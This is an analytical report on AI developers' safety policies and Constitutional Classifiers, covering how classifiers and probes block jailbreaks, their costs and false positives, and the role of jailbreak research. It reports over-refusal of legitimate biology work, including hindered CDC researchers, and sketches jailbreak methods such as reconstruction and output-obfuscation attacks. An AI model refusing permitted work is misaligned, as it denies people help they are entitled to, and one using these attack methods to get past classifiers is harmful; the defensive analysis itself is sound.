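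Other launches changed by restricting who could use the models. OpenAI decided to offer GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Cyber only to approved customers, which fits its argument from trust and reduces the number of people who can attempt a jailbreak. It also makes the vetting more important, because a criminal who steals an approved customer's login may meet fewer obstacles than an ordinary user would.

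In these cases, the rules affected what a company released and who could use it, but no company cancelled a launch because testers had found a universal jailbreak. A cancellation would be stronger evidence that the condition constrains companies, but there may be none because a company that knows it will face a test can build the safeguards in time, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.

### From promises to laws

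Anthropic (2026) describes its policy as voluntary, but GovAI notes that company policies of this kind were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The early promises therefore matter whether or not the companies keep them, because lawmakers used them as a model.

A legal duty allows someone other than the company to enforce a rule, but it does not necessarily make the rule more precise. For example, if a law requires a developer to follow its own safety policy, the duty is only as strict as the policy. If the policy requires "significant obstacles", a court or regulator would have the same difficulty interpreting that phrase as Anthropic had.

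Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain sense. Laws such as SB 53 may define the term by specific thresholds, and Anthropic addresses those requirements in other documents. It also argues that third parties should eventually decide which developers have to justify the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are good enough. Under that arrangement, Anthropic could not have decided alone what "robust" meant for Opus 4.

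### Can companies hold themselves to their own rules?

Critics object that a company that writes, interprets and revises its own rules can always make sure it meets them. The timing of two of Anthropic's revisions makes this objection hard to dismiss.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the part of ASL-3 that covers theft of its models, so that it no longer had to protect them against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees. It explained that the danger came from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. The reasoning is plausible, but the change makes safety under ASL-3 depend more heavily on the classifiers.

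On 26 May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons from models that could "significantly help" attackers such as moderately resourced teams with expert support to models that can functionally substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists. In June, the company judged that Claude Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not reached the new threshold.

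That finding sounds much like the first half of the old definition. But the revision also made the threshold easier to meet in one respect, because the old one required the potential for damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19 and the new one requires only the potential for comparable damage. Mythos 5 might have fallen short of both thresholds. Still, Anthropic made the decision soon after changing the test, and it affects how widely the company must apply its safeguards.

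Defenders of these policies reply that anyone can compare published rules with what a company does. The two revisions support the objection, but they also support this reply, because Anthropic recorded them in a public list of changes. Outsiders might not have noticed changes to an unwritten policy.

Such checks work better for procedure than for substance. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not of whether the results were good. At least 200 employees can read each full Risk Report. A full review by outside experts is required only when the report covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also ask for a review.

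The promise to keep classifiers at least as robust as the first ones is easier to check, because outsiders can attack the released models. If they broke a current model far more quickly than earlier testers broke the first classifiers, that would be evidence that Anthropic had not kept its promise. But attackers also get better with practice, so the classifiers could still be as robust as before.

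## How do input and output classifiers block a jailbreak, and what do they cost users?

The classifiers that Anthropic has promised to maintain are called Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic published papers on two generations of the design, the first in early 2025 and the second in January 2026.

Every classifier misses some harmful requests and blocks some harmless ones. The developer can trade one kind of mistake for the other by changing how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. A classifier that blocked everything would stop every jailbreak, so a robustness figure means little without the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests it blocks.

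### From written rules to training examples

Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content the classifiers should block and allow. In Sharma and colleagues' example for chemical weapons, the blocked list includes acquiring, purifying and scaling up the production of restricted chemicals. The allowed list includes naming common medicines and explaining high-school chemistry. The researchers found the allowed list essential for keeping false positives down, since a classifier also needs to learn which chemistry is harmless.

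Anthropic then turns the rules into training examples using a language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse. This model writes requests in every category, with both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out any refusals.

These examples are too plain to prepare a classifier for real attackers, so Anthropic uses automated tools to create variants. The tools translate the examples, reword them, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combine several of these changes. Anthropic also gives a language model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and has it generate new attacks, some of which are spread over a long conversation. It then adds a large pool of harmless requests, which it collected from contractors rather than from its customers' conversations.

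This method lets Anthropic respond to a new danger by rewriting the rules and generating new examples, without waiting to collect real attacks. But the variations come from techniques already described or ones a language model can invent from them, so an unfamiliar kind of attack may still get through.

### Checking the prompt and the answer

The first generation had two classifiers. The input classifier read the whole prompt before the chatbot replied, while the output classifier saw only the answer. So besides harmful requests, the input classifier learned to block prompts that set up a code or otherwise asked for an answer that nobody could understand without the prompt.

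The output classifier checked the answer as the chatbot wrote it. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. The system stopped the answer as soon as this estimate exceeded a set threshold. Users could therefore read an answer as it appeared, without waiting for a check of the finished text.

One high estimate is enough to stop an answer, so a thousand-token answer gives the classifier a thousand chances to raise a false alarm. To account for this in training, Sharma and colleagues first compared each estimate with the correct label for the whole answer, then gradually switched to comparing the highest estimate so far, max(*p*₁, …, *p*ₜ), because that determines whether a real answer gets through. Using the maximum from the start could have made training unstable, since the classifier would have learned from only one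 token at a time.

The software that stops a flagged answer also has to work. During tests of a prototype, an error let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. One attack looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found the error.

To see what each layer contributed, Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from human red teaming. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with ordinary refusal training. Adding the input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it further to 0.5%. On these prompts, the classifiers reduced successful jailbreaks far more than refusal training did. The first two rates were low, probably because many testers had changed the meaning of the question while trying to disguise it.

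### What the automated test found

The prototype withstood a two-month bounty programme, but it also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. To make the design practical, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the list of allowed content and built the classifiers from a smaller model. They also reset the thresholds to catch as many jailbreaks as possible while keeping false positives below fixed limits on sets of ordinary requests.

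Sharma and colleagues tested the new version on ten questions about chemical weapons, using 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, 5,681 of which had disguises that were not in the classifiers' training data. They report that jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by 23.7%.

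The test was demanding in two ways. The researchers kept only prompts that worked against an unrestricted model. They also counted an attack as successful if the answer covered a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted answer, including at least two harmful ones, whereas the bounty programme had required half the detail. But the attacks were fixed in advance, whereas a human attacker can learn from each failure. In a public trial of a classifier-guarded Claude in February 2025, one team found a universal jailbreak.

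If each try independently succeeds 4.4% of the time, a persistent attacker would need about 16 tries for an even chance of at least one success, though Anthropic's monitoring could detect the blocked ones.

### Why the second generation reads both sides together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed in the first design. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters a harmful request among harmless material and has the model reassemble it. In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker has the model disguise its answer, sometimes so that it makes sense only to someone who has read the prompt. Both attacks exploit the fact that one classifier saw only the prompt and the other only the answer.

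The disguises also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% of the questions right on a test of graduate-level science, but it scored 49% under one such attack and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues were still concerned, because the gap between the two scores suggested that somebody could find an attack that reduced capability even less. Zhu and colleagues later found that jailbreaks only slightly reduced the capabilities of the strongest models, which supports that concern.

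Anthropic addressed this with an "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt first, then checks the prompt and answer together as the chatbot writes the answer. A request scattered across the prompt often becomes recognisable once the model starts to put the pieces together, and a coded answer is easier to recognise beside the prompt that set up the code. Anthropic's existing input classifiers worked well on whole exchanges, so the researchers didn't need a special training method.

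Red teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the earlier design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, just under half the rate. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the exchange classifier cost 50% more to run because it used a larger model to check the answers.

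### What a cheap first check saves

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a lightweight classifier in front of the strong one. The lightweight classifier checks everything, but it can't refuse a request. It can only pass suspicious exchanges to the strong classifier, which decides whether to block them. Its false alarms therefore use some extra computation but don't by themselves block anyone, so the developer can make it very sensitive.

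Suppose the strong classifier uses 3 units of compute to check an exchange and the lighter one uses 1, roughly the ratio in the paper. Running the strong classifier on a million exchanges uses 3 million units. Running the lighter one on all of them uses 1 million, and if it sends 10% of them to the strong classifier, that adds 300,000. The total is 1.3 million units, a saving of 57%.

If the cheap check costs *c*₁, the strong check costs *c*₂ and a share *e* of the traffic goes on to the strong check, the average cost is *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂. This is cheaper than running the strong check on all traffic whenever *e* is less than 1 − *c*₁/*c*₂, which is two-thirds in this example. The actual system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier, but much of the saving came from newer and more efficient models. The updated strong classifier alone would have cut the cost to a third.

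In the example, the lightweight check accounts for 77% of the total computation, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. The next saving therefore had to come from reducing that check's computation further. They replaced it with a probe, a simple formula that scores how harmful the exchange looks, using numbers the chatbot already computes internally while writing its answer. The probe therefore adds almost no computation. By the paper's estimate for one open-weight model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

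If the first check uses almost no compute and sends 5.5% of the traffic to the second, as the probe did in practice, the million exchanges take about 165,000 units of compute. That is about an eighth of the 1.3 million, and Cunningham and colleagues also report a roughly eightfold saving over the previous system.

To reduce false alarms, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word would not flag a whole answer. They also gave most weight to the points where its score for harm was highest, so that the probe could score the harmless opening of a harmful answer as harmless. When the probe passes an exchange on to the strong classifier, the system combines their scores, with a weight of 55% for the probe and 45% for the classifier. This helps because the two tend to make different mistakes.

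A cascade can still miss attacks that its first check doesn't flag. If the probe flagged 98% of attacks and the second stage caught 97% of those, the whole system would catch about 95%.

### How much better is the new system?

The paper compares four systems. The table restates its rates per million.

| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Refusals per million requests | Serious vulnerabilities per million red-team attempts |
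|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 730 | 19 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 380 | 9 |
| Cheap classifier, then strong one | 27.8 | 360 | 9 |
| Probe, then probe and strong classifier | 3.5 | 500 | 5 |

The clearest improvement is that the classifiers now need much less computation. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. A developer that needed 1,000 chips to run a model would need about 10 more for the final system, compared with 237 more for the first.

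The evidence on refusals is less impressive than Anthropic suggests. When Cunningham and colleagues measured a version of the earlier design for the new paper, it refused 0.073% of requests, compared with 0.05% for the final system, a drop of about 32%. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% came from classifiers with different rules, in a sample of earlier traffic. The final system also refused more requests than the two intermediate ones, and the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

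Red teamers made about 198,000 attempts to break the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious vulnerability. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all eight test questions. This is the lowest discovery rate of the four systems, but a single discovery is weak evidence. If the final system had been exactly as vulnerable as the earlier design, the same number of attempts would have produced 3.7 discoveries on average, but one or none about 12% of the time. The rates are also hard to compare because the systems guarded different models and some of the test questions and payments changed.

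The result for the version that runs a lighter classifier before a stronger one should also be read with caution. Bounty hunters found no attack that got the model to answer all the test questions in as much detail as an unrestricted model would. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools. One group's failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that a better-equipped group would fail too.

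### OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI also runs a check that takes little compute before one that takes more, but its first check identifies the topic, while Anthropic's detects signs of a harmful exchange. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of its first check as a "fast, topical classifier model" that determines whether content is related to biology. If it is, the second check determines whether the answer is too dangerous.

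A subject is probably easier to recognise than harmful intent, and a student whose question about cell division is flagged loses nothing if a second system reads the answer and allows it. But if an exchange disguises its subject, the first check could miss it, and the second would then never see it. Anthropic's probe can also miss a disguised subject, although it has the advantage of using the model's internal computations as well as the text.

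The Nuclear Threat Initiative's article *Risky Business* describes these monitors as one of several safeguards that OpenAI put around ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and to avoid giving step-by-step instructions for risky biological work. Automated systems and human experts watched for violations, and OpenAI could suspend accounts or, in extreme cases, contact the police. It also searched social media and ran programmes to find weaknesses to fix.

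Human reviewers can catch misuse that a real-time classifier may miss. The classifier has to decide in a fraction of a second, usually from one conversation, while a reviewer can look at an account's history, where questions that are harmless on their own may form a pattern. But the reviewer may not see the case until after the user has read the answers.

### Claude Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5's classifiers a larger safety margin than it had used for earlier models, accepting that they would flag many harmless requests. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so the classifiers may still flag a harmful request that an attacker has disguised to look somewhat more innocent.

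In cyber security, the problem is that defenders and attackers do much of the same work. Anthropic therefore sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, developing working attacks, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can identify legitimate users more reliably |
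| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, studying how malware works | Allow, although some requests may still fall within the margin |

The high-risk category includes the everyday work of many security professionals. The same request can come from a company testing its own network or a criminal attacking someone else's, and a classifier that sees only the conversation can't check who is asking or whether they have permission. Better classifiers could reduce mistakes in the two lower-risk categories, but in the high-risk category Anthropic also needs to know who the user is.

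Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find software flaws that many other models can also find, because defenders gain more from fixing them than attackers gain from learning about them. But it tries to block searches for complex flaws that normally only top experts could find. As other models improve, more of this work should come to count as low-risk.

### What happens to a blocked request

In Anthropic's own apps, users whose requests are blocked usually still get an answer, though a weaker one. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the system sends blocked biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 5 and blocked hacking requests to Claude Opus 4.8. Users see a notice about the switch and a label showing which model answered. The Opus models have their own safeguards, so they may also refuse the request.

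Rerouting flagged requests to a weaker model makes each false positive less harmful, so a wide safety margin is easier to tolerate. Someone with a harmless question about a blood test gets a somewhat worse answer instead of a refusal. An attacker who triggers the classifier gets a model that is less able to help with dangerous tasks. But for specialists who need what only Fable 5 can do, an answer from a weaker model may be little better than a refusal.

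The practical details add smaller costs:

- The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web pages, so a user can trigger a block without typing anything suspicious.
- After a switch, the conversation stays with Opus until the user changes it back, and the original request may then trigger the classifier again.
- Developers who build their own products on Fable 5 get no automatic switch unless they set one up.
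- Anthropic charges for some biology requests that it blocks before the model has answered. It says this disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards, but a user with a harmless request pays as well.

Rerouting can also mislead people who test the model. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's coding tool recorded a switch between models in a separate log entry, not in the answer itself. Evaluators who did not search the logs could credit Fable 5 with work done by Opus 4.8. The article also says that every Fable 5 user has to let Anthropic keep prompts and answers for 30 days, which reduces privacy even for people who never trigger a classifier.

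Anthropic at first planned to limit how useful Fable 5 was for requests about developing advanced language models, without telling the user. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* reports that the company apologised after an outcry and made the safeguard visible. This safeguard was not aimed at biological or cyber attacks, but safeguards against those attacks involve the same choice about whether to tell users. A hidden limit gives an attacker less information about the classifier, but an honest user gets a poor answer and can't tell why.

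### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

An increase of 0.38 percentage points amounts to 3,800 more refusals per million conversations. This estimate is rough because it rests on about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the increase was not statistically significant. The newer system's 0.05% rate means at most 500 false positives per million requests, because some of the blocked requests may have been harmful.

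Real attackers are probably much rarer than that. Suppose that 20 requests in a million come from someone trying to build a weapon, and that the classifier catches 19 of them (95%). If it also blocks 0.05% of the harmless requests, there are about 500 false positives, and only about one blocked request in 27 comes from an attacker. At a false positive rate of 0.38%, it is about one in 200.

The share of blocked requests that are harmful is *sr* / (*sr* + *f*(1 − *r*)), where *r* is the share of all requests that are harmful, *s* is the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and *f* is the false positive rate. When *r* is tiny, catching more harmful requests hardly changes the result. Even if the classifier caught all 20 harmful requests, only one in 26 blocked requests would be harmful. For half of the blocks to be correct at the 0.05% false positive rate, about one request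 in 1,900 would have to be harmful.

The number of attackers is unknown. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors*, which covers Anthropic's report on misuse between November 2025 and September 2026, describes five biology cases that the company found particularly concerning. These cases are consistent with serious attempts being rare, though they are not a count of everything Anthropic caught. Curious people and hobbyist jailbreakers also ask forbidden questions, so even a correctly blocked request may not come from somebody dangerous.

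A classifier can be useful even when few of the requests it blocks are real attacks. If the harm it prevents is a biological attack, stopping one attacker may justify inconveniencing hundreds of users. But when so few blocks are correct, a single block is poor evidence against the user who triggered it. Repeated blocks are much stronger evidence. If false positives occurred at random at the 0.05% rate, a user who made 100 harmless requests would have about a 5% chance of at least one block, but only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of three or more.

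Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in false positives was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. If 1% of conversations were about chemistry and all 3,800 extra refusals per million fell among them, the classifiers would block 38% of harmless chemistry conversations, while almost everyone else would notice nothing. A working virologist could trigger more blocks in a week than a careful attacker, so nobody could tell the two apart from the number of blocks alone.

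### Who pays in biology

Fable 5's safeguards restricted biologists more than most users. Anthropic released the model in June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked, because it judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company wanted to offer the model for other work while it developed a more precise classifier, rather than delay the release for everyone by weeks or months.

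Even specialists find it hard to separate harmless biology from harmful biology. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on snake venom. Anthropic adds that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous work as ordinary research.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a narrower classifier. To build it, the company rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and outside experts, generated new training examples and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own testing, the new version sent biology requests to the weaker model about 85% less often. People asking about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology gained most, and doctors could get more help with clinical work.

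Such a large reduction suggests that the original classifier blocked a great deal that Anthropic considered harmless. It also shows the advantage of written rules, which let the company change the boundary in several weeks. But Anthropic didn't report how many harmful requests the narrower classifier catches. It said only that the classifier still generally responds to harmful and dual-use research, so outsiders can't tell from the announcement whether the change weakened protection.

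Professional researchers gained much less. The classifier still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic does not recommend Fable 5 for professional biology or drug development. Alexandra Sanderford, one of the company's safety leaders, defended this kind of restriction, saying that Anthropic accepts "some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution", according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*.

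This caution may get in the way of public health work. Digital Trends, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, says that Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were trying to work with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. This is a serious kind of problem, but the summary does not show how large it was. It does not name the Claude model or say whether the interference delayed the response.

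Bloomberg Government's *CDC Takes Back Seat as Hantavirus Tests US Health Response* (2026) describes a deadly hantavirus outbreak on the cruise ship Hondius in early May, about a month before Fable 5 came out. If the CDC researchers were working on that outbreak at the time, they were probably using an earlier Claude model, so neither Fable 5's broad classifier nor its later narrowing would explain what happened to them.

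OpenAI has made a different tradeoff. According to Digital Trends' summary, its executives have been reluctant to have models refuse large numbers of biology questions, because public health workers and drug researchers rely on the answers. Fewer legitimate users are refused as a result, but the second monitor, human reviewers and account bans have to stop more of the misuse.

Vetting users partly solves this problem because it provides information about them that a classifier lacks. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to some Claude models with less restrictive biology safeguards. But getting approved takes effort, and approval helps in an outbreak only if the researchers already have it or can get it quickly.

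## How much of the deployed protection came from published jailbreak research?

Published jailbreak research helped Anthropic decide to build Constitutional Classifiers, and the company used published attacks to train and test them, as its own papers document. The papers don't show that Anthropic needed the research, because its staff were doing much of the same work and wrote some of the attack papers themselves.

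### What Anthropic used

Both papers on Constitutional Classifiers cite their sources, so outsiders can compare what Anthropic took from the literature with what it produced itself.

| Purpose | Taken from published work | Produced by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that refusal training was not enough | An automated attack that academics published in 2023; an attack using very long prompts that Anthropic published in 2024 | Experiments in which training on past attacks did not reliably protect against others |
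| Training the classifiers | Known jailbreak techniques | The constitution and the examples generated from it |
| Testing the classifiers | Techniques from two benchmarks, HarmBench and StrongREJECT; a way of combining attacks from a third, h4rm3l | Ten questions about chemical weapons; attacks that internal red teamers found |
| Limiting false positives | WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations; OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusals | Samples of Claude.ai traffic |
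| Reducing the cost of the second generation | Research on probes | A new way of training probes; more efficient models |

The published attacks had their greatest influence on the decision to use classifiers at all. Sharma and colleagues explain that developers commonly collected successful attacks and trained their models to refuse them. The two attacks in the first row of the table still worked on models trained this way. Anthropic also tried the method and found that the protection did not reliably carry over, for example from ordinary text to code. The researchers write that these limitations led them to explore classifiers, but they don't say whether the published attacks or the in-house experiments influenced them more.

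Published attacks contributed less to the training data. A language model generated attacks from known techniques, but these and the harmless questions that balanced them generally made up less than 2% of the training examples. Anthropic left both out of the version it tested on chemical weapons, because the harmless questions were so similar to harmful ones that they made it harder for the classifiers to distinguish the two.

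The classifiers generally became more robust as the researchers added more ways of rewriting the training examples. But the paper doesn't separate the effect of published jailbreak techniques from that of simple translation and rewording, so outsiders can't tell how much protection the published techniques added. Sharma and colleagues did test one of their own ideas separately, and found that adding examples based on the list of allowed topics improved robustness by more than 40%.

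Anthropic relied more on published work for its tests. Many of the disguises in its machine-generated jailbreak prompts came from the literature, but it applied them to its own questions about chemical weapons rather than to the public lists of forbidden requests that critics find trivial. The classifiers also stopped most prompts with unfamiliar disguises, so they evidently didn't need an example of each published attack to block it. This limits the credit due to any single attack paper.

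Anthropic adopted few of the defences that academics had proposed. Sharma and colleagues say that making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge often fails to remove all of it, and they consider filtering that knowledge out of the training data too inflexible. They were unsure that training a model's internal processing to resist harmful requests could work as well as classifiers against universal jailbreaks. Classifiers were also practical because Anthropic could add them without changing how it fine-tuned the chatbot.

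Probes are the main exception. Sharma and colleagues mentioned them as an alternative in 2025, and a year later Anthropic used one as the first check in its second-generation system. Cunningham and colleagues say their training method is closely related to one in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, a 2025 paper by McKenzie and colleagues. One of the most useful published ideas in the newer system therefore came from research on reading models' internal computations rather than on jailbreaks. Anthropic developed the exchange classifier, the other main improvement, in response to weaknesses it found in further tests of its own first design.

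The papers contain less evidence about OpenAI. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by OpenAI researchers on filtering undesirable content, which also used machine-generated training examples. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as other examples of a two-stage check. These citations show that Anthropic's researchers knew of OpenAI's work, but they don't show that academic jailbreak papers shaped OpenAI's biology monitors.

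### People who did both kinds of work

Anthropic's 2024 paper on the long-prompt attack shares nine authors with the first Constitutional Classifiers paper. One of the nine, Ethan Perez, helped lead both classifier projects. He was also first author of a 2022 paper on using language models to attack other language models, an idea that Anthropic's automated red teaming builds on. At OpenAI, Sam Toyer, who co-wrote the StrongREJECT benchmark, also worked on a 2024 paper about making models more robust by letting them reason for longer.

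Outside organisations contributed too. Staff at Haize Labs, a company that tests AI systems, helped write the first paper. The company also attacked prototypes of the classifiers, as did the UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan, a security company founded by academic jailbreak researchers. The UK institute, its US counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI later attacked versions of the second-generation system.

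Sharma and colleagues thank Javier Rando, the best-known critic of jailbreak papers, for his feedback. They also cite Llama Guard 3 Vision, which he helped develop to classify conversations about images. He clearly doesn't object to safeguards, or to everyone who studies attacks.

These careers support the argument that jailbreak research trained people who later built defences. They are weaker evidence that the papers were necessary, because many of these researchers might have learned the same skills inside a company.

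### Do successful attacks help defenders?

Researchers usually rank jailbreak attacks by how often they succeed, but a developer also needs to know which attacks will help it build a better defence. In *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether attacks that succeed more often also lead to better defences. They built defences from different sets of attacks and measured how well the defended models resisted a separate set of jailbreak prompts.

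An attack's value to a developer depends on which other attacks the developer already has. Suppose a defence built from attack A blocks 50% of test jailbreaks, and one built from attack B also blocks 50%. A and B expose the same weakness, so a defence built from both still blocks only 50%. Attack C exposes a different weakness. A defence built from C alone blocks 30%, and adding C to A, B or both raises the total to 80%.

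The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, divides the credit by averaging each attack's contribution across every order in which the developer could add the attacks. The table shows how many percentage points each attack adds in each order.

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 50 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 50 | 30 |
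| C, A, B | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 50 | 30 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 25 | 25 | 30 |

C gets the most credit even though it is the least useful on its own. The three values add up to 80, the total protection. A developer with time for only two attacks would block more by choosing C and either A or B, which together block 80%, than by choosing A and B, which are the most useful separately but together block only 50%.

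For *n* attacks, the Shapley value of attack *i* is (1/*n*!) × Σ [*v*(*P* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*P*)]. The sum covers all *n*! orders of the attacks, *P* is the set of attacks that come before *i* in a given order, and *v* measures how good a defence built from a given set of attacks is. Ten attacks have 3,628,800 orders and 1,024 possible sets, and each set requires a new defence and a new round of tests. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested some of the sets and trained a small model to predict the results for the rest. In an experiment with the chatbot Qwen2.5-7B, they trained this model on 150 sets, and its predictions for 150 others correlated with the measured results at about 0.91.

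The most relevant experiment tested ten kinds of attack on Llama-3-8B, a small chatbot that anyone can download. The researchers defended the chatbot by adding examples to its prompt, and took their test requests from two public benchmarks. They ranked the attacks by how often each succeeded against the undefended chatbot and by how useful each was as the defence's only source of examples. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.215, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Automated attacks that add an optimised string of text had the highest success rate, 62%, but ranked seventh for usefulness. Role-play attacks ranked second for usefulness, although they never succeeded against the undefended chatbot.

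This is weak evidence that success and usefulness are unrelated. With only ten kinds of attack, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.7, so the true relationship could be fairly strong. The differences in usefulness were also small. On a scale from 0 to 1, the most useful attack scored 0.904 and the seventh scored 0.846. The correlation also uses each attack's value on its own, not its Shapley value, so it doesn't measure how much an attack adds to a larger collection.

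Another experiment, on Ministral-3-8B, gave mixed results. The researchers scored each defence mostly on how well it resisted jailbreaks, but a fifth of the score depended on not refusing harmless requests. The undefended model scored 0.20.

| How the researchers chose the attacks | Score with two attacks | Score with four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| At random (average of five sets) | 0.62 | 0.53 |
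| Highest success rates | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Zhou and colleagues' method | 0.85 | 0.94 |

Choosing the two most successful attacks worked no better than choosing at random, but choosing the four most successful worked nearly as well as the researchers' method, which picked three of the same four. A developer that collects many attacks may therefore lose little by ranking them by success rate, at least with this chatbot and this defence.

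Shapley values don't always identify the best set either. In 90 simulated cases with 20 attacks each, choosing the three to nine attacks with the highest Shapley values achieved about 61–69% of the possible improvement over a random choice. Building sets of the same sizes by adding whichever attack helped most at each step achieved about 83–85%. These cases used invented numbers, not real jailbreaks, so they test the selection methods but provide little evidence about which attacks are useful in practice.

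The study used only small chatbots and fairly simple defences. None of its experiments involved a classifier guarding a commercial product, so it can't show which published attacks improved Claude's protection. The method also makes sense only when the attacks a developer collects change the defence it builds.

Still, Anthropic had a similar experience with its classifiers. Many attacks that its automated tool counted as successful didn't actually answer the harmful question, and training on them made the classifiers worse. So Anthropic kept only attacks that produced much the same information as an unrestricted model would.

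### Which attack papers were worth writing?

Rando asks researchers to decide whether they are looking for a new vulnerability or just a better attack on an old one. He would welcome attacks on supposedly robust systems and studies of new kinds of product, such as AI agents. But he sees little value in showing that a slight variation on a patched attack still works, because researchers already know that such patches leave the underlying weakness in place.

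The citations in the first Constitutional Classifiers paper mostly support this distinction. Sharma and colleagues cite about a dozen works on attacking models. Most introduced a kind of attack or a way to generate attacks automatically, and few appear to be small improvements on earlier ones. The list probably understates the influence of minor papers, since a benchmark such as HarmBench collects techniques from many authors. But nothing in it suggests that Anthropic needed a steady supply of new role-play scenarios.

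Some of the credit also belongs to people outside academia. Sharma and colleagues open with two examples of universal jailbreaks. One comes from a public collection by a pseudonymous user called Pliny, and the other from an academic study that collected and tested prompts other people had invented and shared online.

According to Sharma and colleagues, none of the successful reports in Anthropic's bounty programme for the prototype used Pliny's technique or the long-prompt attack, two well-known jailbreaks that worked on models without classifiers. The best reports mostly relied on rewording questions to sound harmless, or on getting very long answers that scored well under the grading system. Anthropic would have learned little about improving its classifiers from another paper showing that an old technique works on an unguarded chatbot.

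The weaknesses that led to the exchange classifier are much closer to what Rando recommends. Testers used them to defeat a system that had withstood thousands of hours of attack, and Anthropic changed the system's design as a result. But the weaknesses came from Anthropic's own testing programme, which had advantages that ordinary academics lack, such as details of the system and payment for results.

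If Rando and colleagues are right that the field can't tell whether it is advancing, a developer can't pick the best defence just by reading the literature. Anthropic built its own questions, grading system and attack collection, which is consistent with that view, although a company worried about chemical weapons would have needed specialised tests anyway.

Defenders of jailbreak research usually point to what the whole field has achieved, while Rando mainly asks what the next paper would add. Both can be right, because the first demonstration that an automated attack worked across several models gave developers a reason to doubt refusal training, and the fiftieth variation added almost nothing to it.

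### Would companies have built the safeguards anyway?

Every developer could read the published research, so nobody can compare companies with and without access to it, and any answer has to rely on indirect evidence.

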